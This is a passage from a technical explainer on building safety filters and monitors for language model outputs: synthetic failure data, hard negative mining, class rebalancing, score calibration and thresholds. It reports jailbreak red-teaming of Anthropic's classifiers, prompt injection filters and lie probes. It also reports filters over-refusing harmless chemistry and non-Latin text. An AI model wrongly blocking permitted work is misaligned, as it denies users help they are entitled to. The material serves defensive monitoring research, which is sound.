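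The instruction task was harder only when the training examples were of a different kind from the test examples. When they were of the same kind, the median was between 7 and 11 for all three tasks. Replies can fail to follow instructions by refusing without reason, contradicting a document or adding unrequested details, and training on one such failure did little to help the probe detect the others. High-stakes situations had more in common with each other. A probe trained without the kind of situation in the test still made 95% of the improvement, compared with two thirds for instructions.

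Before they have a single real failure, developers can test whether a probe trained on one kind of bad example recognizes others. Someone worried about invented facts could generate invented citations, quotations and statistics, train a probe on the citations alone, and measure how well it recognizes the other two. If it does well, a few kinds of generated examples may be enough. If it does badly, the budget should go toward listing and generating more kinds.

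The test overestimates how well probes work on real conversations, though. Checkervarty's probes for high-stakes conversations had an average AUROC of 0.98 when tested on a different kind of generated conversation, but only 0.87 on real ones. For instructions, the figures were 0.80 and 0.59, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The scores may fall because generated conversations resemble each other in ways that real ones don't. The three tasks ranked in the same order in both cases, so the test is better for comparing failures than for predicting how well a filter will work.

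The model that wrote the examples, the model being probed and the level of detail in the prompt together explained less than 10% of the variation in how many examples a probe needed. But whoever writes the prompt still has to know which kinds of examples to ask for. When the prompt gave only a definition of following instructions, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.71 with 590 examples, while probes trained on the real test distributions reached 0.98.

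### Removing the marks of generated text

A filter trained on generated failures can learn to recognize their source instead of the failure, as can one trained on samples from an altered model. It helps to generate the harmless examples as well, but the filter can still learn to rely on writing style if the model writes bad examples differently from harmless ones.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a user-prompt filter trained on about 1.23 million records built this way. The report warns that generated prompts tend to be more grammatical, more uniform and more explicit about their purpose than prompts from real users. To avoid this, the developers gave the generating model a real prompt to imitate in length, tone and vocabulary, and had it write a harmful request and a harmless one in that style. They also corrected for length, because the model tended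 to write more than they asked for.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which deals with Portuguese legal messages, offers a way to check for leftover marks:

1. Train a simple classifier on surface features only, such as the length of the text or the presence of a certain phrase.
2. Shuffle the labels many times to see how well such a classifier can do by chance.
3. If the classifier beats chance on the true labels, find the feature responsible and rewrite the examples.
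4. Plant a known giveaway in a copy of the data to make sure that the test would notice one.

If the generated failures average 200 words and the harmless outputs 80, length alone would separate most of them, and the test would reveal this. But some surface features may be genuine features of failures, and removing those would throw away useful information. The test also can't rule out subtler marks that a large classifier could pick up, so the developer still needs a few real failures to test the filter on.

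### How well filters trained on generated data work

By 2025, developers were training whole filters mainly on generated data. The best-documented are Anthropic's classifiers for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few companies would want to wait for real examples of such content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. They had a model without safety training write requests and answers for each kind, then translated and rephrased them for variety.

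The first version of the filter was robust but impractical. About 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. None succeeded, but the filter would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, with a much longer list of allowed content among other changes, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. It stopped 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training. Its robustness grew with the amount of generated data and the number of ways the team varied it.

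Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) cut refusals further in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their system flagged 0.05% of real traffic during a month-long trial in which it didn't block anything. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the official program had found universal jailbreaks in an earlier version, so finding none in a test of this length doesn't guarantee that none exist.

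A false positive rate of 0.05% is low enough for rare failures. With 90% recall, a filter with that rate would have a precision of about 64% on the 0.1% failure. But the flag rate on real traffic doesn't measure recall, and the testers' results cover determined attackers, not accidental failures. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve the classifiers. More of the same data may not help, since their probe did no better when they trained it on more than about a quarter of the examples.

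Other filters trained on generated data are less accurate. The smaller of the two *HaloGuard 1.0* models missed 9.5% of harmful prompts on average over seven public benchmarks and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The developers compare this favorably with much larger open models, but they used the training portions of some benchmark sources as style examples, which may have improved the results. At a base rate of 0.1%, these error rates would give a precision of about 2%, although the harmless prompts in such benchmarks are probably harder to classify than ordinary ones.

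In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the best probe trained on generated conversations caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model tested. Checkervarty later used the same four test sets with a different model, and a probe trained directly on those sets had an AUROC of 0.98. So probes seem able to do the task, and at least part of the shortfall probably comes from the generated training data.

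Training a filter on generated data can improve its performance on real records. *ATBench* (2026) reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 generated records of AI agents at work made it better at judging the safety of real ones. This is more convincing than a good score on held-out generated records, because learning to spot marks left by the generator would not have helped on real records.

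Generated examples are hardest to trust when the failure depends on what the model knew or intended. For example, a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, whereas a threat is a threat no matter who wrote it. Researchers at Anthropic report that lie detectors have done poorly on generated data sets, possibly because the detectors learned from lies that the model itself hadn't told. To test this, the researchers got open-weight models to lie in 12 settings and trained each model to recognize its own lies.

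## Choosing harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

A filter's precision depends on hard negatives, the harmless outputs that look bad, and a random sample contains few of them. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 20,000 outputs contains about 19,980 harmless ones, but the filter would have passed most of those anyway, so training on them changes little.

Hard negatives matter more as the failure becomes rarer. The first section's filter has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Harmless outputs make up 16% of its flags when 5% of outputs are harmful, and 91% when 0.1% are. The table shows how precision would change if the developer reduced the false positive rate and kept recall the same.

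| False positive rate | False flags per million outputs | Precision at a 0.1% base rate | Precision at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 91% | 1% |

To raise precision from 9% to 91%, the filter has to stop flagging about 9,900 harmless outputs per million. It already lets the other 99% of harmless outputs through.

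As a filter's false positive rate falls, random labeling becomes a poor way to find its remaining mistakes. Among 20,000 random harmless outputs, the filter would wrongly flag 200 at a false positive rate of 1%, but only two at 0.01%. At the lower rate, hard negatives (harmless outputs that resemble harmful ones) are as scarce as rare failures, so the developer has to search for them too.

### Mining the filter's false alarms

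The standard search method is hard negative mining:

1. The developer trains a filter on the known bad outputs and a random set of harmless ones.
2. The filter scores a large pool of outputs that it hasn't trained on.
3. The developer takes the harmless outputs with the highest scores, which are the filter's worst false alarms, and drops near-copies.
4. The developer adds these outputs to the training set as negatives, retrains the filter, and repeats the process with a fresh pool.

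The loop for finding hard negatives is almost the same as active learning, and one set of labels can serve both purposes. In the first section's example, a crude classifier flagged 19,500 outputs, of which 500 were bad. The other 19,000 are hard negatives that the developer has already paid to label.

Scanning a fresh pool is also a way to measure the false positive rate with little labeling. At a base rate of 0.1%, a filter with 99% recall and a 0.01% false positive rate flags about 1,090 of a million outputs. Labeling those flagged outputs gives the number of false positives. Dividing that number by a million gives a close estimate of the rate, because nearly all the outputs in the pool are harmless, however many bad ones the filter missed.

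### Why object detection needed it

The method comes from computer vision. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces it to the mid-1990s, when Sung and Poggio used it to train a face detector. Such detectors slide a window across an image and decide whether each position contains the object. Nearly every position shows only background, so there could be as many as 100,000 background examples for each object. Later detectors, which checked only promising regions, still had about 70.

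Most of that background is easy to recognize, so training on all of it would waste computation. Sung and Poggio first trained their detector on all their faces and a small random set of background examples. They then ran the detector, added its false alarms to the background set, and trained it again.

Felzenszwalb and colleagues later proved that a version of this procedure, which also discards examples that have become easy, ends with the same classifier as training on the full data set. Their proof applies to support vector machines, a type of classifier whose boundary depends only on the examples close to it or on the wrong side of it. No such guarantee exists for the neural networks that developers now use as filters.

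Neural networks also posed a practical problem. They train through hundreds of thousands of small updates, and stopping to scan a large pool would slow them down. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore moved the search inside each update. The network computes its prediction error on about 4,000 candidate regions from two images and trains on the 128 with the largest errors. It skips regions that overlap heavily with one already chosen, so that one confusing spot doesn't fill the batch.

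On a standard benchmark, this raised one network's mean average precision (precision averaged over levels of recall and types of object) by 2.4 points. The previous method used background regions that partly overlapped an object, on the assumption that hard negatives would be there. It missed uncommon but difficult backgrounds elsewhere in the image. A developer who guesses which harmless outputs will confuse a filter could likewise miss some of them.

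### Bad outputs in a pool assumed to be harmless

In object detection, people had already marked the objects in the training images, so the rest could safely count as background. Unlabeled model outputs have no such marks. Treating them all as harmless is risky because mining selects the outputs for which that assumption is most likely to be wrong, even though it would be right for 99.9% of the whole pool.

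In a pool of a million outputs, 1,000 of them bad, a filter with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 990 bad outputs and 9,990 harmless ones. If the developer labels all the flagged outputs harmless and adds them to the training data, 9% of the new labels are wrong, which is 90 times the share of bad outputs in the whole pool. Taking only the highest-scoring outputs makes this worse. If the top 1,000 include half of the bad ones, 50% of the new labels are wrong.

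A developer with 500 correctly labeled bad outputs would be adding 990 more that are mislabeled as harmless, which would train the filter to pass the failures it is supposed to catch.

When flagged outputs are all labeled harmless and used as hard negatives, the share of wrong labels equals the filter's precision, so it rises as the filter improves. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, 91% of these supposed hard negatives are bad outputs.

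The solution is to have people label the mined outputs before any enter the training set. Labeling all 10,980 flagged outputs would use a little over half of the 20,000-label budget. Labeling a random 2,000 would yield about 1,820 hard negatives and 180 new positives.

Later rounds need more careful labeling. Suppose a labeler catches 95% of bad outputs, as in the earlier section on labels. In the first round, the labeler would pass about 50 of the 990 bad outputs, which would make up only 0.5% of the outputs labeled harmless. When the false positive rate is 0.01%, the same 50 mistakes would be mixed with only 100 truly harmless outputs, so a third of the "harmless" labels would be wrong. Checking those 150 outputs a second time would take little work and would catch nearly all the mistakes, if the second labeler doesn't repeat the first one's errors.

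Generated hard negatives can have the same flaw. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used an automated attacker to produce extra training examples for their early classifiers. They left this data out of a later version because the supposedly benign examples were too similar to the harmful categories and made the training data noisier.

### Contrast templates

Developers can also write hard negatives to correct a particular mistake. An early version of OpenAI's moderation filter classified the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. A filter can learn this shortcut if a group's name appears mostly in hateful training examples. Markov and colleagues also found that an unbalanced training set could lead the filter to flag anything in the form "X is hateful". They looked for such shortcuts by having people probe the filter and by removing words from texts to find the phrases responsible.

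To correct the bias, they wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish". Filling the blank with a demographic group produced a hateful example, and filling it with an object, such as "black blanket", produced a harmless one. The two sentences share the same structure and insult, so the filter has to learn that the hateful one is hateful because it combines the insult with a group of people.

These templates produced the 69,000 sentences described in the previous section. The sentences raised the area under the precision–recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. Very roughly, this means that false flags per correct flag fell from 1.4 to 0.8.

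Written hard negatives may fix false positives only on text that closely resembles them. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested filters for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions to hijack an AI system. The researchers added 419 harmless prompts containing security-related language to the training data. This eliminated false positives on similar, template-like prompts, but the problem remained on 872 harmless prompts from outside sources, which were closer to real traffic. They repeated the experiment with 100, 200 and 300 added prompts to rule out the number of examples as the cause. Hard negatives mined from real traffic should work better, because they come from the outputs the filter will have to judge.

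### How harmless topics improved Anthropic's classifiers

Better harmless examples can also help a filter catch more bad outputs. The constitution for Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers listed harmless topics, from high-school chemistry to making a sandwich. It also listed everyday uses of suspicious-sounding language, such as scaling up agricultural production.

When the team removed the examples generated from this list, the classifiers were much worse at stopping attacks, even though they still had a fixed pool of other harmless text to learn from. Including the examples improved robustness by more than 40%.

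The likely reason is the threshold, which the developer sets so that the filter flags few harmless conversations. If chemistry homework scores 0.9, the threshold has to be above 0.9, and an attack that scores 0.8 gets through. If training on harmless chemistry lowers the homework's score to 0.2, the developer can set the threshold at 0.3 and catch the attack.

The team then removed one group of topics at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics unrelated to chemistry, which these classifiers were meant to ignore. Each removal made the classifiers worse, and no group was clearly the most important. Some hard negatives therefore come from outside the subject closest to the failure. In preliminary experiments, the team also reduced false positives by finding topics that the classifiers blocked too often, adding them to the harmless list and retraining.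 This amounts to hard negative mining with whole topics instead of single examples.

The classifiers still misclassified some hard negatives. They rarely blocked ordinary traffic, but they blocked an additional 3.4% of real conversations about chemistry. They also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. More examples may therefore help little if the filter isn't capable enough to distinguish harmless from harmful text on the subject.

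### HaloGuard's mix of examples

Astroware AI built its prompt filter, *HaloGuard 1.0*, around hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The training data is 48% hard negatives, 35% harmful prompts and 17% ordinary harmless prompts. The hard negatives teach the filter that a question about malware can come from someone defending a network, while the ordinary prompts keep it from flagging prompts unrelated to a forbidden topic.

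To create the boundary examples, the developers divided each harmful topic into narrow subcategories and listed the legitimate requests most likely to be mistaken for harmful ones. Prompts about committing arson, for example, share words such as "accelerant" and "ignition point" with prompts about fire investigation. A model then wrote harmful and harmless prompts that matched in topic and vocabulary but differed in intent. Another model checked that each prompt fit its label, because an example labeled harmless that contains usable harmful instructions would teach the filter to allow them.

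On English benchmarks, the smaller model had the 4.3% false positive rate mentioned earlier, and the technical report gives both 3.5% and 4.7% for the larger one. Wrong benchmark labels explain few of these false positives. When the developers reviewed a large set of the filter's apparent mistakes, they judged that the label was wrong for only 3% of the false positives, compared with 77% of the apparent misses.

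The filter did far worse in some other languages. For each language group, the table shows the share of training data that was harmful or near the boundary, and the smaller model's false positive rate.

| Language group | Harmful examples | Boundary examples | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 44.6% | 16.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% | 53.7% | 22.5% |
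| Arabic script | 27.7% | 50.5% | 22.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 49.0% | 62.7% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 55.4% | 68.5% |

The developers attribute the high false positive rates for Indic and Southeast Asian languages partly to a shortage of harmful examples. Their figures don't support this, since the other three groups had even smaller shares of harmful examples and far fewer false positives. A large share of boundary examples didn't prevent the problem either, because the Indic languages had the largest share. The quality and variety of the translated examples may matter more than the proportions, but the developers didn't test this separately.

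An earlier version of the filter learned a shortcut, treating non-Latin writing as a sign of harm, because the developers had translated only the harmful prompts. It rated the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. This ordinary sentence had become a hard negative because the training data contained no similar text labeled harmless.

### When hard negatives lower recall

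Hard negatives can't replace ordinary harmless examples. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a filter whose only harmless training examples came from 450 safe requests containing an alarming word. Between 7% and 11% of ordinary prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, therefore received scores near 1. The threshold had to rise to 0.9995, which reduced recall to 40%, and to 18% on outside test data.

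Training on both alarming and ordinary safe requests restored the results of a version trained without the alarming ones. Increasing the number of alarming requests from 450 to 1,500 did not help further. When the ordinary text came from a different public collection, the thresholds again rose above 0.99 on WildChat prompts, so ordinary examples should come from the traffic that the filter will judge. Similarly, *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a filter adapted to a local language setting, found that a training mix closer to real data produced five to nine times fewer false positives than balanced mixes.

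*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, limits the mix to three negatives for each positive. The developers include the hard negatives first, then fill the remaining places with examples of other kinds of harm and ordinary harmless text. With 1,000 positives and 1,200 hard negatives, 1,800 places remain. But a developer with 500 positives and the 19,000 hard negatives from active learning would fill all 1,500 places with hard negatives, so it would be safer to reserve some places for ordinary text first.

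Too many harmless examples of any kind can also make a filter miss more harmful prompts. When HaloGuard's developers expanded it to 46 languages, translated harmless prompts grew to about 66% of the data, and the filter missed more harmful English prompts. They then limited the number of examples from each language.

Even a sensible mix can lower recall somewhat, because hard negatives lie close to real failures. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) measured this in a model trained to refuse harmful requests without a separate filter. Adding harmless requests from near the boundary to the training data cut wrongful refusals of similar requests from 33% to 4%. Refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 92% to 88%, so the share that got through rose by about half. That increase might be worth accepting for mildly offensive content but not for weapons instructions.

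One way to limit the loss is to add difficult positives at the same time. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) built a filter for sensitive or malicious documents and, to help train it, generated 2,500 safe documents that looked dangerous and 3,000 dangerous ones that looked safe. The filter wrongly flagged only five of 250 safe documents in the main test, but there was no version trained without the generated documents for comparison, so it's unclear how much they helped. Shrivastava and colleagues' method has a similar safeguard because it selects the hardest examples of both classes. If the network starts to miss objects, those objects rank higher and return to training.

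After each round of mining, the developer should compare the old and new filters' recall on bad outputs kept out of training, with both thresholds set to give the same false positive rate on fresh traffic. A small test set can hide a loss of recall. With 100 bad outputs, the drop from 92% to 88% would be only four more misses, which could easily be due to chance.

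## Training the filter on an altered class mix and setting its threshold

Once a developer has searched for failures, written some and mined hard negatives, the training set has a very different mix of outputs from the model's traffic. Bad outputs may make up half of the training set but only 0.1% of what the model writes. The filter's scores reflect the failure rate in the training set, so they are far too high on real traffic unless the developer corrects them.

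Developers accept this because training on the natural mix is inefficient. A classifier is usually trained to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which for each example is the negative natural log of the probability it gave to the correct label. Suppose a batch contains 999 harmless outputs that the classifier already rates 99% likely to be harmless, and one bad output that it rates only 10% likely to be bad. The harmless outputs add about 0.01 each to the loss, or 10 in total, and the bad output adds 2.3, so about four fifths of the loss comes from examples that the classifier already gets right.

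### Four ways to rebalance training

| Remedy | What it changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | Repeats the bad examples or adds variants of them | The classifier may memorize the few it has |
| Undersampling | Drops most of the harmless examples | Discards hard negatives along with easy ones |
| Class weights | Multiplies the loss on every bad example | The effect can fade in neural networks |
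| Focal loss | Shrinks the loss on examples the classifier already gets right | Wrong labels gain influence, and scores stop being probabilities |

Oversampling and class weights are nearly equivalent, since giving an example a weight of ten has the same effect on the total loss as including it ten times. The best-known way to make variants of bad examples is SMOTE, which picks a bad example, picks one of its nearest bad neighbors, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them. SMOTE needs numerical data, so for text a developer would have to apply it to embeddings rather than to the sentences themselves.

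Undersampling takes little compute but wastes labels. If 20,000 random labels include 20 bad outputs, balancing the classes means keeping 20 harmless outputs and dropping 19,960. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 200 of the original harmless outputs, and the balanced set would probably contain none of them.

Focal loss targets easy examples instead of a whole class. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for the same object-detection problem that led to hard negative mining. If q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, then

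focal loss = −(1 − q)^γ × log(q)

where γ controls how strongly the loss favors hard examples. With γ = 2, an example that the classifier gets right with 90% confidence counts for a hundredth of its usual loss, while one that it gets wrong keeps at least a quarter. In the batch above, the total for the 999 harmless outputs falls from 10 to 0.001, and the loss on the bad output only from 2.3 to 1.9. A class weight can't separate easy from hard in this way because it treats every harmless example alike.

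Focal loss therefore has much the same effect as hard negative mining and shares its weakness, because it concentrates training on any bad output mislabeled as harmless.

None of the four remedies adds examples of a new kind of failure. If a developer has 20 bad examples and all of them are invented citations, repeating each one a thousand times won't teach the filter to recognize an invented quotation. Even SMOTE, which creates synthetic examples, only interpolates between examples the developer already has.

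### What rebalancing achieves

Most of the apparent benefit of rebalancing comes from effectively lowering the threshold. A classifier trained on the natural mix scores most bad outputs below the default threshold of 0.5 and so misses them. Rebalancing improves recall by raising all the scores, but lowering the threshold would also improve it.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) compared SMOTE with no resampling on many tabular data sets. SMOTE won 83.5% of the comparisons on G-mean, which combines the accuracies on the two classes at a fixed threshold. It won 49.7% on ROC-AUC, which measures only how well the classifier ranks examples, and 34.3% on the area under the precision–recall curve. With random forests and gradient boosting, two strong methods for tabular data, tuning the threshold without resampling beat SMOTE even on G-mean.

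Published results are more favorable. According to Intharah and colleagues, 68 of 69 studies that proposed a new method reported that it was the best. The remaining study was the only one with a preregistered protocol. An independent benchmark of 85 oversampling methods found that SMOTE improved ranking on average, but the benchmark included neither a strong tree ensemble nor a tuned threshold.

Medical data support the same conclusion. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained risk models on ten clinical data sets (605,842 patients) after rebalancing the two classes to equal size. Random oversampling, random undersampling and SMOTE lowered ROC-AUC by 0.002, 0.004 and 0.01, respectively, and all three made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

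These results come from tables with a modest number of columns, and the outcomes in the clinical study were at least 18 times as common as a 0.1% failure. They are weaker evidence about language models that read text. Rebalancing may still be necessary for some learners. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that when one class is rare, a standard decision-tree method often prunes the whole tree to a single node that predicts the common class. Dropping easy harmless examples also saves computation, which matters when the filter is a large language model. But a developer shouldn't expect rebalancing to make the filter much better at telling bad outputs from harmless ones.

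Class weights can also lose their effect as a neural network trains. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favor of one animal to 256:1 in favor of the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data the networks made much the same predictions whatever the class weights. The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases.

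The effect of the weights probably fades because a large network can eventually classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to sacrifice one class for the other. A simple model has to make some mistakes, and the weights determine which ones. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that the effect also fades in image networks, but that weights still helped simpler models on imbalanced data. Many developers fine-tune a filter for only one or two passes over the data, so weights probably still matter there, but the size of the effect depends on when training stops.

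### Correcting scores for the change in mix

The section on active learning converted scores into probabilities for a filter trained on equal classes. A similar formula works for any mix, as long as the two classes themselves look the same in training and in traffic. Let π be the base rate in traffic and π′ the share of bad examples in training. By Bayes' rule, the odds that output x is bad are

odds in training = L(x) × π′ / (1 − π′)

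odds in traffic = L(x) × π / (1 − π)

where L(x) is how many times more probable x is among bad outputs than among harmless ones. L(x) is the same in both lines, so dividing one by the other removes it. Taking logarithms gives

log-odds in traffic = log-odds in training + log(π / (1 − π)) − log(π′ / (1 − π′))

To correct the scores, the developer adds the same number to the log-odds of each one. For a filter trained on 50% bad examples and used where 0.1% of outputs are bad, that number is −6.9. It lowers the log-odds of a 0.9 score from 2.2 to −4.7, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

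| Bad share in training (π′) | Correction to the log-odds | True chance at a score of 0.9 | Score at which half of outputs are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −6.9 | 0.9% | 0.999 |
| 10% | −4.7 | 7.5% | 0.991 |
| 2.5% | −3.2 | 26% | 0.96 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 90% | 0.5 |

Statisticians have long used this correction for case-control studies, in which researchers deliberately recruit a higher proportion of sick people than the population contains. According to documentation from the software company SAS, in logistic regression such sampling shifts only the intercept, the constant term in the log-odds, and leaves the estimated effect of each variable unchanged.

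Adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order, so the correction can't make a filter better at ranking. It only helps the developer interpret the scores, and it assumes they were correct probabilities for the training mix. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that scores from a filter trained with focal loss aren't correct probabilities. At γ = 2, the score that minimizes the loss for an output with a 5% chance of being bad is about 0.25. The paper provides a formula that converts such scores into correct probabilities.

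A different error occurs when class weights stop affecting the network. A developer who weighted the classes to count equally would use π′ = 50%, which makes the correction too large. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) proposes estimating π′ from the model's predictions instead of the class counts.

### When the classes themselves have changed

The formula is exact only under prior shift, where the proportions of the classes change but the examples within each class remain typical of it. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of a disease that becomes more common but has the same symptoms. Randomly dropping harmless outputs satisfies this condition because the remaining ones are still typical. The methods for collecting examples in the previous sections mostly don't satisfy it.

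The correction can fail badly with active learning. In the first section's example, a crude classifier flagged 19,500 outputs and people labeled all of them, finding 500 bad ones. Bad outputs make up 2.6% of this training set and 0.1% of traffic, so the formula divides the odds by about 26, which lowers a score of 0.5 to 0.037. But people labeled every output that the classifier flagged, so an output of that type is just as likely to be bad in traffic as in the training set, and the original score of 0.5 was right.

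Hard negatives cause a similar error. Training on them already lowers the scores of suspicious-looking outputs, and the formula then lowers those scores again. Training on written or generated failures changes what the bad class looks like. If they are more blatant than real failures, the filter will give real failures lower scores than the formula assumes.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested the formula after SMOTE, which also changes the bad class itself by adding synthetic examples. With gradient boosting on five data sets, the formula left the calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, at about 0.09. Isotonic regression, which rescales the scores using labeled data kept out of training, reduced it to 0.026.

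Liu attributes the calibration error to the synthetic examples, but the same models had an error of 0.082 without SMOTE. Most of the error therefore had another source, and no correction for the class mix could have removed that part. The result still supports checking scores against fresh labels instead of relying on a formula.

The labels should come from a random sample of real traffic, or from a stratified sample with the right weights. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), which concerns medical triage, describes a simple procedure:

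1. Split the labeled sample into three parts.
2. On one part, find the constant that makes the average corrected score equal the observed share of positives, then leave it fixed.
3. Use another part to set the thresholds.
4. Measure the results on the remaining part.

With a 0.1% failure rate, 20,000 random labels contain only about 20 bad outputs, or about seven in each part. Seven is enough to estimate the constant roughly but too few to learn a new scale, so a stratified sample is the better choice.

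*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, a 2023 study of medical images, found that decision rules tuned on development data didn't carry over when the prevalence changed. Recalibrating for the new prevalence reduced the expected loss from decisions by 25% on average.

### Setting the threshold by cost

With accurate probabilities, the threshold depends only on how bad the two kinds of mistake are. Let q be the probability that an output is bad, c_FP the cost of blocking a harmless output and c_FN the cost of letting a bad one through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c_FP, and releasing has an expected cost of q × c_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

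q > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the filter should block every output with more than a 1% chance of being bad. Blocking outputs just above that threshold is the right decision even though about 99% of them are harmless.

The 1% threshold stays the same at every base rate, but the corresponding raw score rises as bad outputs become rarer. For a filter trained on equal classes, that score is 0.16 when 5% of outputs are bad, 0.91 when 0.1% are, and 0.9999 when one in a million is. A developer who eliminates most cases of a common failure but keeps the old raw-score cutoff will block far too many harmless outputs.

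Elkan proves that multiplying the number of harmless training examples by c_FP/c_FN and keeping the threshold at 0.5 produces the same decisions as training on the original data and using the cost threshold. But he recommends training on the original data and then adjusting the threshold. One advantage is that the developer can change the costs later without retraining. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) contrasts this approach with MetaCost, which relabels the training data according to cost and requires retraining whenever the costs change.

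The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does with a flagged output. If it only draws another sample, the loss is a fraction of a second of computing time. If it refuses a user or interrupts a human reviewer, the harm is much greater. The losses for all outcomes must also be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticizes a widely used table of lending costs that listed a cost for turning away a good customer but none for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. Similarly, if blocking always requires another sample, the extra computing time must be counted for bad outputs too.

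c_FN is hard to quantify. Redwood's filter rejected sentences that scored above roughly 0.2%. If the scores were true probabilities, that threshold would imply that a missed injury was about 500 times as bad as a needless rejection. The team based the threshold on output quality, not on that ratio.

### Setting the threshold by flag rate or quality

Redwood's approach makes sense when a single false alarm does little harm but many can make the remaining outputs worse. The developer lowers the threshold step by step, has raters compare filtered and unfiltered outputs at each step, and stops before they notice a difference. This sets the threshold without requiring an estimate of how much harm a failure would do.

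Setting the threshold for a fixed flag rate is easier still. To flag 0.1% of traffic, the developer scores a random sample of outputs and puts the threshold at the score that one in a thousand exceeds. This needs no labels and works even if the scores aren't probabilities. When failures are much rarer than flags, the flag rate nearly equals the false positive rate.

A fixed flag rate works badly for more common failures. If 0.1% of outputs are failures, a filter that flags 0.05% of outputs can catch at most half of them, however accurate it is. The flag rate also doesn't adjust when the failure rate changes, so if a new model fails ten times as often, the filter still flags the same share of outputs.

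Developers can choose thresholds that maximize recall while keeping false positives under a limit. For their 2025 classifiers, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tried many pairs of thresholds, one for the prompt filter and one for the response filter. They kept the pair that caught the most attacks while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations. They set looser limits of 5% for single-turn conversations and for a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

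Even a threshold based on real conversations may produce a different refusal rate on other traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two later systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Both rates were acceptably low, but one was almost twice the other.

### Two-stage filters

A developer can avoid part of this tradeoff by using two classifiers. A cheap classifier reads every output and sends the suspicious ones to an expensive classifier, which decides what to block. A false alarm from the cheap classifier costs only one call to the expensive one, so the cost formula gives the cheap classifier a very low threshold. If a call costs a cent and a miss costs $100, the cheap classifier should send on any output with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being bad.

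Suppose the cheap classifier has 99% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the expensive one has 97% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and their mistakes are independent. Out of a million outputs with a base rate of 0.1%:

| | Total | Escalated | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 1,000 | 990 | 960 |
| Harmless outputs | 999,000 | 49,950 | 500 |

The two-stage system has a precision of 66%. The expensive classifier alone would block 970 bad outputs and 9,990 harmless ones, for a precision of 9%. If the expensive classifier costs 100 times as much per output as the cheap one, the two-stage system costs about 6% as much as the expensive classifier alone, because the expensive classifier reads only 5% of outputs.

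The two classifiers' thresholds should be set with different goals. The second, heavier classifier never sees a bad output that the first, lighter one misses, so the first one's threshold has to be low enough to catch nearly all of them. The second one's threshold controls how many users are wrongly refused.

Some systems let the fast classifier decide clear cases and escalate only scores near its threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a safety filter of this type. Widening the band of escalated scores takes more compute and reduces misses, though it barely changed F1 in four of five tests. On toxic text, the threshold was 0.15, and a band of 0.15 around it sent most samples to the slowest classifier, presumably because the band reached down to zero, where most harmless text scores. When failures are rare, the right threshold is often a probability close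 to zero, so it's safer to define the band in log-odds.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

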